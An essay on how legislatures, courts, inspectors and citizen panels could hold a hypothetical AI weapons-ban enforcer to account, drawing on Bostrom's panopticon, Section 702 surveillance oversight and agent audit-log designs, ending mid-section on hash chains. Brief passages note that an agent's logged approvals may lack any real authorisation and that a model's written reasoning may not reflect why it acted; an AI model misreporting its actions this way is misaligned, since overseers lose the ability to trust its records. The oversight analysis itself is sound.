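# How Democratic Bodies Could Hold an AI Weapons-Ban Enforcer to Account

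## What would an AI weapons-ban enforcer do, and why would it be hard to hold to account?

An AI weapons-ban enforcer is an AI system that would enforce a ban on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and on any others that can kill on the same scale. It would watch for weapons work, judge whether what it saw was banned, and step in to stop work that was. Nobody has built such a system. The open problem for democratic government is whether any outside body, such as a legislature, a court, an inspectorate or a panel of citizens, could act as its overseer by finding out what it did, correcting it, and compensating the people it wronged.

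International law already forbids biological weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate to check whether states comply. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an "AI verification system". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the declaration unexpected. The United States had opposed verification mechanisms for more than two decades. But The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance. Verification also stops well short of enforcement, because a verifier reports to governments, which then decide what to do, whereas an enforcer would act on its own findings. Descriptions of such an enforcer come from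 more speculative work.

### A ban that could outlast the vote

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence would let people build institutions that pursue a chosen goal faithfully for millions of years. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper's examples of goals include keeping future decisions democratic and enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. Nothing in the argument requires an institution that pursues one of these goals to pursue the other. An institution could enforce the ban indefinitely while the voters who once wanted it lost every means of changing how the institution worked.

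Such an institution might come from a bargain in which groups with serious disagreements jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems the military means to enforce it. If the institution had uncontested economic and military dominance, it could afford to watch everyone else. The authors make a rough estimate of the cost. In 2022, eight graphics processors with a combined speed that probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, and the price of computation had historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. On those trends, even one human-level AI watcher per person would take up a small fraction of what the economy could produce. They think far less surveillance would probably be enough, and the first use they list for it is to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction.

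These claims are about whether such an institution is feasible, and the paper does not claim that anyone should build one. It also leaves room for democracy within the institution, which could prevent revolutions and still let the population change the system by voting. The paper suggests that the best kind of stability might be stability against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as voting.

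Giving an overseer the power to correct the enforcer would be difficult. Rival powers would trust a joint enforcer largely because none of them could turn it to their own ends once it was set up. An overseer would have the kind of control they wanted to remove, and each of them would worry about who might capture the overseer. So the founders would have to agree in advance whose corrections count, and the enforcer would have to distinguish a lawful order from an attempted takeover.

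### Bostrom's panopticon

The best-known argument for an arrangement like this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. No one has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting illegally, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world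 output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Deterrence fails there because some people do not mind getting caught. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The remaining option is to intercept them while they prepare. That requires very close monitoring, and some form of global governance for states that decline to monitor their own citizens. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

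Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" is the most detailed picture of such enforcement. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and audio, and algorithms classify the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When they detect something suspicious, the feed goes to a human "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who watches and listens, then decides whether to speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. An arrest may follow in the small fraction of cases where the wearer carries on after repeated warnings. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hold back names and faces until an investigation needs them. Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring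 the entire world would take less than 1 per cent of world output.

Bostrom devotes one sentence to oversight of all this, writing that AI mechanisms and human overseers closely monitor the officers to prevent abuse. He doesn't say who appoints those overseers or what they can do when they find abuse. The monitoring he describes also covers only the officers, although the algorithms determine which feeds an officer sees. In a note, he sketches a variant in which 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised feed and vote on whether it deserves investigation, with 10 per cent in favour enough to send it to the authorities. Citizens would then help screen single cases, but they would have no say over what the algorithms look for, and 90 of them could object without stopping a referral.

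Bostrom calls the details illustrative and isn't recommending the scheme, so it would be unfair to hold these gaps against him. He names several dangers, including despots who become impossible to remove and a world government that falls to a harmful ideology with no rival left to expose its failures. He expressly offers no judgement on the overall balance. In his view, the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and governance, roughly in proportion to its probability, but other reasons might outweigh it.

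In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously but calls the panopticon an extreme solution and doubts that its benefits outweigh its harms. He notes that most existing surveillance regimes have had little external oversight in their design or operation. He finds this encouraging because it means that obvious remedies remain untried. He proposes work on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. "Provably" means with very strong guarantees, including mathematical proof where the subject allows it. He leaves the design for later. His optimism seems only half right. Some of the missing oversight is surely due to neglect, but some is missing because surveillance depends on secrecy, and better intentions won't change that.

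### Watching, judging, intervening

In Bostrom's scheme, a human officer decides whether the algorithm's output leads to an arrest. A full enforcer would remove the officer or leave them too little to decide to make a difference. It would then combine the powers of watching, judging and intervening. Watching means collecting data from purchases, travel, laboratory records and sensor feeds. Judging means using that data to issue a flag, a judgement that a person or site may be breaking the ban. Intervening is the coercive act that follows, such as an asset freeze, a seizure or a detention.

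In one hypothetical case, a second-year doctoral student in biology orders supplies from two vendors because one has run out, borrows time on a machine in another department, and flies abroad twice in a term, once for a conference and once to see her family. Each act has an ordinary explanation, but together they happen to resemble a pattern the enforcer associates with banned work. The enforcer flags her, seals the laboratory she shares with six other people, and orders her detention at the airport.

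Laboratory scientists would probably be among the first people an enforcer watched. Bostrom suggests modest first steps, including better tracking of key biological materials and equipment, closer monitoring of scientists within laboratories, and stricter customer checks by suppliers. Governments already regulate some ordinary laboratory purchases. For example, Homeland Security Newswire lists a report in *Science* on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA.

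Each power can go wrong in a different way. Watching can harm the student even if she is never flagged, because her records may leak or she may drop a good research topic to avoid attention. Judging requires a threshold for how probable banned work must be before the enforcer raises a flag. Bostrom mentions, as an extreme measure that a frightened state might try, locking up anyone to whom unreliable indicators assign more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Of the people just above that threshold, about 99 in 100 would be innocent. Where to set the threshold is a political choice, but in a system that learns from data, it may not exist as a number that anyone chose. Intervening raises the question of whether the response is proportionate. Bostrom notes that a milder policy could bar weak suspects from the relevant equipment. Under that policy, the student would have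 lost some weeks of work but would not have been locked up.

An overseer therefore needs to know which power failed, because bad data, a bad inference from good data, and an excessive response to a reasonable suspicion need different corrections. The separation also matters when designing the system, since a state could let the enforcer watch and flag suspected violations but reserve detention for a court.

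### What holding it to account would involve

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration writing about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, which means giving the forum information. The forum can then ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition fits the enforcer better than the looser use of the word, which often means little more than good government.

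Accountability requires all of these parts. If the enforcer published every flag it raised, that would be transparency, which Bovens considers useful but insufficient for accountability because no particular body has to scrutinise the flags. A committee that could question the enforcer but never affect it would also fall short, because for Bovens the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from providing information as a courtesy. He interprets "consequences" broadly. An ombudsman without formal powers can still secure redress, and a forum with a veto can block or amend a decision.

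Bovens had officials and public organisations in mind, and they care about fines, dismissal and disgrace. These penalties have no obvious meaning for software. When an enforcer errs, it needs correction, which could mean lifting a flag, moving a threshold or suspending a power. The people and institutions that run it need to face the familiar penalties and pay damages. Both are necessary, because dismissing a minister would not stop the enforcer from flagging students as before, and retraining the enforcer would not compensate this student. Someone must also be able to impose these consequences in practice. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who counts "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning" as part of accountability. A legislature lacks that capability if it has the legal right to suspend the enforcer but no technical means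 of doing so.

### Four difficulties

Secrecy withholds the information needed to hold an enforcer to account. In Bostrom's alternative history, the government cannot explain its ban on physics research without giving away the discovery. The physicist Leo Szilard faces the same problem, since he cannot explain the danger to his colleagues without spreading it. The student's case would work the same way on a smaller scale. Telling her which combination of purchases and journeys led to the flag would tell everyone which combination to avoid, and the enforcer's data also include private information about millions of other people. Bostrom acknowledges the objection that a government that uses secret information to justify drastic acts becomes dangerously unaccountable. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the combination of secret process and opaque AI a "double black box". Bostrom suggests "structured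 transparency", under which each party sees only what its legitimate task requires, as a possible solution.

Even with full access, an overseer may be unable to question the enforcer usefully, because the system's reasons are hard to read. *AGI and Lock-in* cites work in which a team at OpenAI came to understand a small part of one neural network in great detail, after a lot of labour. People could not do that for every part of a large network, though AI tools might. The paper notes significant uncertainty about how interpretable future systems will be, but concludes that an institution willing to spend heavily on transparency could more likely than not achieve a high degree of it. That conclusion is reasonable for the case it considers, an institution checking that its own AI systems remain loyal. A court that wants to know why the enforcer flagged a student would be in a weaker position,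 because it is outside the institution, has a smaller budget, and would probably rely on tools the institution supplied.

People judge less carefully when they must review many cases quickly. Recent military practice gives some idea of the scale. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* (2026), a Russian-language report that relays The Washington Post, reports that American forces used an AI chatbot to identify almost 1,000 strike targets in the first day of the war with Iran. Targets in a war are not flags under a weapons ban, and the figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked them. Still, if each took an hour to review, one day's targets would take about 125 people a full eight-hour shift. Governments have shown little willingness to require such review. RTVI also relays that a draft UN text on autonomous weapons included a provision that a human should check AI-selected targets before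 a strike, but American and Russian diplomats removed it. The November 2026 conference in Geneva then extended the talks, with a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to Times Leader's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Some interventions are irreversible. When an asset freeze ends, the owner gets the money back, perhaps with interest, but the student cannot get back her three weeks in detention or the experiments ruined in the sealed laboratory. Accountability as Bovens defines it comes after the fact, so it can offer her an apology and a payment at best. The natural remedy is to require a court's consent before any irreversible act, which in effect gives the court a veto. But Bostrom warns that the lead time could be as short as hours or days once a dangerous discovery becomes public, and a judge who waits for better evidence before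 allowing action against the student would also delay action against a real plotter. Because mass death is irreversible too, a system built to prevent it will tend to act early and harm innocent people like her.

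## How well do legislatures, courts and citizen bodies oversee secret surveillance today?

Democracies already ask legislators, judges and inspectors to supervise secret surveillance on a very large scale, and some of that surveillance has the same purpose as an enforcer's would. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies compel American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The court that supervises this collection has approved it for four topics, including the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026). This programme should be easier to oversee than an enforcer, because people make its decisions and it produces intelligence rather than automatic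 detentions.

### Legislatures

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways a legislature can supervise an agency. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators look for violations on their own initiative by examining samples of the agency's work. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to notice violations and complain, then respond to the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators rationally prefer fire alarms, because patrols take a lot of resources and legislators spend much of the time examining conduct that turns out to be fine.

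Fire alarms work badly for secret surveillance, because people who don't know that an agency is reading their messages have no reason to complain. The biology student whom the enforcer detained at the airport would at least know that something had happened to her, but her colleagues, whose purchases it also tracked without ever flagging them, wouldn't know they had been watched. So secret surveillance needs patrols, which legislators have the least incentive to carry out. In most of the countries that researchers have compared, the law also limits what patrols can examine.

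In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) examined whether six legislative bodies could lawfully be notified of the deployment of an autonomous cyber weapon while it was planned or under way. They scored each body on its legal access to classified material, its power to compel evidence, its ability to meet in closed session and to publish findings, and whether its mandate covers AI or cyber operations. Five of the six had legal access and could meet in closed session. But because of exclusions in the same statutes, the researchers concluded that at most one body, the pair of intelligence committees in the US Congress, could lawfully be notified.

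| Body | What stands in the way, on Malik and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|
| US congressional intelligence committees | Nothing, for covert action by intelligence agencies; military cyber operations go to other committees |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | The committee and the prime minister must agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| Australian Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | The statute excludes particular operations, whether past, present or proposed |
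| French parliamentary intelligence delegation | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
| German Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Its remit leaves out the armed forces' cyber units, and the government can refuse some information |
| Indian Standing Committee on Defence | It has no legal right to classified briefings |

Malik and colleagues explain this pattern as a bargain in which governments let parliaments see secrets in return for a promise not to second-guess operations in progress. Their conclusion is slightly too strong for Britain, where the Justice and Security Act 2013 also lets the committee consider operational matters that the prime minister refers to it or that an agency discloses voluntarily. A willing government could therefore tell the committee about a live operation. But the committee has no right to be told, and it would need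 that right most when the government was unwilling.

Even in the United States, what Congress learns about an operation depends on who carries it out and how officials classify it. American law requires written notice within 48 hours of certain sensitive military operations, such as an attempt to kill or capture a particular person, and of any "sensitive military cyber operation". Other offensive military cyber operations can wait for a quarterly briefing that covers all such operations together. Malik and colleagues mention only this briefing when they discuss offensive cyber operations. If an enforcer under military command disabled a laboratory's computers, Congress might hear about it within two days or in a quarterly summary, depending on whether the operation counted as sensitive. A government that wanted less scrutiny would have a reason to classify it as not sensitive.

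Malik and colleagues propose that a government should notify a designated legislative body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilians. The notice would confirm that the government had established internally who deployed and commanded the system, and that someone had assessed proportionality. It would also identify the targets and foreseeable side effects, but leave out the classified evidence. Since officials could easily write an empty notice, legislators could question in closed session the technical staff who did the review. Malik and colleagues reason that keeping false testimony consistent over several rounds of questions is much harder than writing a false summary. The notice is a form of what McCubbins and Schwartz call "fire-alarm" oversight, and the questioning is a form of "police-patrol" oversight. Malik and colleagues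 know of no direct test of this design, and they leave open whether legislators would have the incentive to use it.

Malik and colleagues base their proposed legal change on Canada's system. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians may review any national security activity unless the activity is ongoing and the minister decides that a review would be injurious. The minister must give reasons and can block the review only until the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would keep this arrangement and add a duty to notify when an operation is authorised, so that someone outside the executive has a record from the start.

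This would work for a single cyber attack, but less well for an enforcer, whose surveillance would run for as long as the ban did. A minister could defer the review indefinitely on the ground that the operation had not ended. The proposal also exempts purely defensive systems, and a government would surely describe a weapons-ban enforcer as defensive. For the Canadian model to be useful here, a legislature would have to give the deferral a fixed end date and treat each intervention as a separate operation.

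The scoring deserves some caution. Malik and colleagues coded the statutes themselves, then compared their codes with those from three separate instances of a large language model. Agreement among the instances was high overall, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.82 (0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect), but only 0.24 on whether a body can compel evidence. The instances' codes matched the researchers' exactly in just 53 per cent of cells, though they also showed that exactly one of the six bodies could receive a notice. Malik and colleagues say this check doesn't replace a second human coder. The instances could also share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three lawyers from different countries would be.

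### The American surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a panel of federal judges that reviews secret applications, usually with only the government present. To monitor someone inside the United States, or an American abroad, the government must show the court probable cause for that target. In 2025 the court issued 278 orders of this kind, covering about 606 targets. Under Section 702, the court instead approves, for up to a year, the categories of intelligence and the rules for collecting, storing and searching it. The agencies then choose the targets themselves, without a judge ruling on each one. ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, nearly 600 times as many as the individual orders covered.

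Besides the written rules, the judges see notices of violations, the results of internal reviews and follow-up reports throughout the year. They can narrow or end the government's authority if they are dissatisfied. In February 2025 the court refused an application to collect intelligence on drug trafficking because two agencies' rules did not spell out the stricter legal standard for information about Americans. The government amended the rules, and the court approved them in April.

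Most of the controversy is about what happens to the data after collection. Foreign targets talk to Americans, so the collection includes many Americans' messages, which the FBI and other agencies can search without a warrant. Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff ran more than 278,000 searches that did not meet the legal standard, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The subjects included Black Lives Matter protesters, people who took part in the attack on the Capitol, journalists, members of Congress and victims of crime. A coalition letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* also lists 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court described the violations as "persistent and widespread".

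The exposure of these searches led to reforms. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that restricted FBI searches, wrote the bureau's approval procedures into statute, and required escalating penalties for staff who broke the rules, including consequences for their supervisors. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet, puts the FBI's searches for Americans at 119,383 in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The number fell by 94 per cent between 2022 and 2025, despite rising by 34 per cent in the final year. ODNI said it had "slightly increased" that year, as quoted in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), whose author favours the programme, cites an official finding that 98.5 per cent of the FBI's searches for Americans now comply with the rules. At that rate,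 about 110 of the searches in 2025 broke the rules.

This is probably the best evidence that oversight can change how a secret programme is run. But the reforms worked on people who could lose their jobs. The official reviewers worried that some FBI agents had become reluctant to run searches they were allowed to make. An AI enforcer would not fear dismissal, so a legislature that copied these rules would have to build the restraint into the system or impose the penalties on whoever controls it.

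The figures also have a serious gap. An analyst can run a permitted search on a foreign target and then filter the results to messages involving one American. On 17 March 2026 the court objected to such filters in a ruling that the government has kept secret. According to press reports relayed by IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court considered this filtering a search of that American, and analysts had done it without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, which is strongly critical of the programme, points out that agencies did not log these steps as searches, so the audits and annual counts could miss them. Goitein (2026) had already told Congress in January that the true number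 might be much higher because the FBI had failed to track all its searches.

The 98.5 per cent compliance rate thus covers only what the agencies chose to record as a search. An enforcer would have the same problem if it examined the student's travel history in an intermediate step that its designers did not count as a flag. Its overseers could check every flag and find nothing wrong.

The court authorised another year of collection in the same ruling. By law, the government had until 13 September to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. It did neither, and in late October two senators accused it of hiding evidence of "serious abuses" while it sought to renew Section 702. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed. The court detected a problem that the public figures had missed, but the public learned of it from journalists.

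### A law that expired and a programme that did not

Congress appears to have a stronger power over Section 702, because the law expires unless legislators renew it. It expired on 12 June 2026, a day after the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. Democrats opposed an extension after Trump selected Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). That dispute was the immediate cause of the lapse and had little to do with the court's findings.

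Collection has continued despite the law's lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that under the law's transition rules, orders already in force last until they expire, and the court had issued a year's approval in March. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that this approval runs until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. Unless Congress acts before the approval expires, the government would then generally need an individual court order for each target. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, and critics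 still wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages.

An expiry date on the enforcer's powers would be another obvious safeguard, since the legislature would have to renew them every few years. The American case suggests two weaknesses. Legislators may vote on renewal for reasons unrelated to how the programme behaves, and the date has little effect if existing authorisations remain valid after it. A legislature that wanted leverage would have to specify that the enforcer's powers end on the expiry date, and accept the risk of a gap in enforcement.

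Opinion on the programme does not divide neatly by party. Jim Himes, the Democrat due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, has called it the country's "most rigorously overseen" surveillance programme and said he has seen "zero evidence of abuse", according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). He may well be right that no other American surveillance programme gets as much attention, which is worrying because even this one had searches that nobody logged.

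Ordinary courts have contributed less, largely because they have to wait for a case. Police arrested Agron Hasbajrami at a New York airport in 2011, and he learned that Section 702 had supplied some of the evidence only after he had pleaded guilty and begun his sentence. Common Dreams' *Boosting Reform Calls, Judge Finds FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches Unconstitutional* reports that in December 2024, thirteen years after the arrest, a federal judge ruled in his case that warrantless searches of Section 702 data violated the Constitution. CSIS's *Section 702* reports that the surveillance court has taken the opposite view four times, and argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds.

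### Inspectors inside the executive

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American agency with access to classified information, reviews counterterrorism programmes and advises the executive branch. Shortly after returning to office in January 2025, Trump fired all three of its Democratic members, as Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) recounts. This left the five-seat board with one member, two short of a quorum. Its staff kept working and produced the April 2026 report that contains the 98.5 per cent figure. They also described the FBI's filtering tool in that report and said that the bureau now records its use as a separate search. By contrast, Wired found that none of the seven fact sheets the government issued in March mentioned the court's findings.

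The board's staff could therefore still partly inform the public, but a president who can dismiss the board's members can also decide how independent it is. The FBI's own auditors had similar trouble. The bureau closed the office that audited its Section 702 searches in May 2025, according to Mother Jones. In October the Justice Department's inspector general described the office as understaffed and being merged into another division, and declined to conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past". A government fact sheet in March 2026 still cited that office's reviews as a reason for confidence.

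Britain's inspectors have a firmer legal position. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's decision to issue a surveillance warrant generally takes effect only when a senior judge approves it, an arrangement known as the "double lock". The judges work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose staff also inspect how the agencies use their powers. A separate court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, hears complaints against the agencies and can examine secret evidence.

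The best-known failure under this system concerned how MI5, the domestic security service, stored data. In 2019 the Commissioner, Adrian Fulford, called MI5's handling of some intercepted material "undoubtedly unlawful" because it lacked proper controls on copying and deletion. His inspectors had been visiting MI5 since 2017, but they learned of the problem when MI5 reported it. In 2023 the Tribunal found serious failings going back to late 2014 and faulted the Home Office for failing to make adequate enquiries. It declared the conduct unlawful but did not quash the warrants. Once the inspectors knew of the problem, Fulford's office did force changes in how MI5 managed data. Inspection was difficult because, as with the American filters, the agency knew its own systems far better than the inspectors did.

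The European Court of Human Rights examined an older version of the British system in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021). It accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards", which means independent authorisation at the start, supervision while the operation runs, and independent review afterwards. It would judge a national system by whether the law clearly sets out:

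- the grounds for authorising bulk interception, and the circumstances in which someone's communications may be intercepted;
- the procedure for authorisation, and the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
- the precautions for sharing it, and the limits on how long an agency may intercept and keep it;
- supervision by an independent authority, and independent review after the fact, both with powers to deal with violations.

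The old British system failed because a minister rather than an independent body authorised warrants, because applications did not describe the categories of search terms analysts would use, and because analysts could use search terms linked to an identifiable person without prior internal authorisation. Britain had by then replaced the law, and the double lock addresses the first of these criticisms.

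The requirement about search terms would be the hardest for an enforcer to satisfy. A judge can assess a list of email addresses or types of keyword before anyone uses them. But a learning system might associate banned work with thousands of combinations of purchases, journeys and laboratory bookings that nobody wrote down. The judge could still approve the kinds of data the system may use and the kinds of conduct it may look for, but that would be looser than the authorisation the court had in mind.

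### Citizen bodies

Citizens have had the most influence over surveillance that their governments disclose in advance. Oakland, California, set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents fought plans for a citywide surveillance centre. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments that want new surveillance technology must submit a proposed policy and an impact assessment to this volunteer commission before the city council votes. Oakland banned its departments from using facial recognition in 2019. The commission can only advise, so its influence depends on whether councillors listen. It is also hard to separate the commission's influence from that of the public campaign that produced it.

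Civilian review of the police can give citizens the power to investigate but not to decide. New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board examines complaints about individual officers and can recommend discipline, but the police commissioner can reject its recommendations. By Bovens's standard, the board can question and judge, but someone inside the police department controls the consequences.

Randomly selected panels have handled serious national questions. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 citizens chaired by a judge, recommended a change to the country's abortion law in 2017, and voters approved one in a referendum the following year. But its members heard their evidence in public. A panel that reviewed an enforcer's flags would need to see secret data, which normally requires a security clearance. Vetting would change who sat on the panel, because it tends to be harder on people with foreign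 relatives or debts and gives the executive a say in the membership. It might exclude people like the student, who has family abroad, even though an enforcer might flag them.

Security clearance may not be essential for citizen reviewers. The procedures for handling classified evidence in American criminal trials expressly do not require jurors to have a clearance, even though they may see classified material introduced by either side. Jurors see only the evidence that a judge has allowed in a single case, which seems a more realistic model for citizen review than giving a panel unrestricted access to the enforcer's data. Citizens could also decide questions that involve no secrets, such as which kinds of records the enforcer may collect and how many innocent people it may reasonably inconvenience. Bostrom's 100 citizens would instead vote on individual feeds.

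### Deeks's double black box

These bodies have so far mostly overseen secret decisions made by people. Ashley Deeks argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that AI will make each of their tasks harder, because even the programmers of many AI systems generally cannot tell why a system made a particular recommendation. An overseer who wants to know whether a secret act was lawful must also work out whether the use of the AI tool was lawful, how good its recommendation was, and who is responsible if it made a mistake. When people make a secret decision, someone inside can explain it, even if they refuse to, but officials who rely on AI may not fully understand the decision themselves.

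Deeks would still rely heavily on the traditional overseers, namely Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. She suggests that Congress model a law for high-risk national security AI on the one for covert action, or at least require regular reports, and perhaps create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports a lecture in which she proposed requiring the president to approve high-risk uses. Deeks also looks to foreign allies, technology companies, and states and localities, which sometimes have information or infrastructure the government needs. She claims only that these bodies "can sometimes see behind a curtain of secrecy" and sometimes have leverage.

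Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, welcomes the analysis but doubts that existing models will transfer so easily. Rules on covert action and war powers are designed for distinct acts that the executive can report, whereas an AI system may run continuously in the background. Congress would have to decide which AI-assisted decisions require notice, whether it needs the data or simulations of how the system works, and whether its members and staff could evaluate either. The objection also applies to an enforcer, which might make millions of small judgements between interventions, and a legislature would learn little from being notified of them all.

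Patel also doubts Deeks's expectation that the surveillance court would demand training data and error rates on its own initiative, and suggests that Congress order the government to supply them. She wants stronger internal oversight offices with guaranteed staff, and wants more court opinions and inventories of high-impact AI systems published. She argues that past declassified opinions show the government can reveal more about secret programmes than it usually admits. She wrote this in July 2025. The unpublished ruling of March 2026 has since weakened the case for relying on publication duties, because the government missed a deadline Congress had set in law and the surveillance went on.

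Some of the other checks have weakened too. Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* describes a September 2025 panel at which Deeks said that technology companies seemed less interested in ethics than when she began her book. Martin Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown, argued that pressure from the Trump administration prevents government lawyers from acting as an internal check. Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota warned that AI could let the president enforce the law on a far larger scale, act before the other branches can react, and monitor whether government workers comply with the president's priorities.

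Rozenshtein's last point matters because nearly every overseer has depended on information from people inside or close to the surveillance system. Journalists' sources revealed the court's objection to the search filters, MI5 reported its own failure to the Commissioner, and the *Big Brother Watch* case followed disclosures by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. An enforcer that did most of its own watching and judging would employ few such people, and it might also be watching them.

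## What would the enforcer have to record, and how could anyone trust the record?

An enforcer's overseers would depend heavily on its records because they would have so few insiders to alert them. The records would need enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct a decision. The outsider would also need a reason to believe the records, since the enforcer would write most of them itself.

### What one entry must contain

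Suppose that a court examines the biology student's case a year after her detention. It would need a log entry with at least these fields, filled in here with invented details:

| Field | In the student's case | What a court could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data consulted | Two supplier orders, one machine booking, two return flights | Whether the records were accurate |
| Model version | The exact software and settings in use that day | Whether a rerun gives the same result |
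| Rule applied | The pattern of banned work and the threshold in force | Whether anyone had lawfully approved the rule |
| Score | 1.3 per cent, against a threshold of 1 per cent | How weak the suspicion was |
| Alternatives considered | A call to her supervisor; a temporary bar on some equipment | Whether a milder step would have done |
| Intervention | Laboratory sealed; student detained for three weeks | Whether the response was proportionate |
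| Authoriser | A named judge or officer, and the order they gave | Who answers for it |
| Time | When each step happened | Whether approval came before the detention |

The list of data should include records that pointed towards innocence, such as the first supplier's notice that it had run out of stock. It should also preserve each record as it stood at the time, because an airline might later correct a booking, which could make a reasonable inference look foolish. The enforcer should log each search separately, even if it raises no flag, because audits could otherwise miss it, as with the unlogged filtering of Section 702 data.

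*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype of something similar for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. The prototype separately records the action the agent proposed, the command that ran, and what changed as a result. This would help the court if the enforcer had proposed two hours of questioning but the student had spent three weeks in a cell. The prototype deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between model versions. A separate problem is that the written reasoning may not reflect why the model acted.

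The authoriser field is the easiest to fill with a worthless entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's interface logged a confirmation under an employee's account, but the separate server that issues permissions had no matching record. The confirmation shows only that the interface recorded a click. The student's entry should therefore point to an order in the court's own registry that names her, the measure and its length. Even a genuine order would not show that the judge had understood the case. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that current logs mainly record inputs, outputs and errors, although many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor human oversight.

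### Hash chains and Merkle trees

An append-only log lets an overseer detect later changes to its entries. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short number, 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same number.

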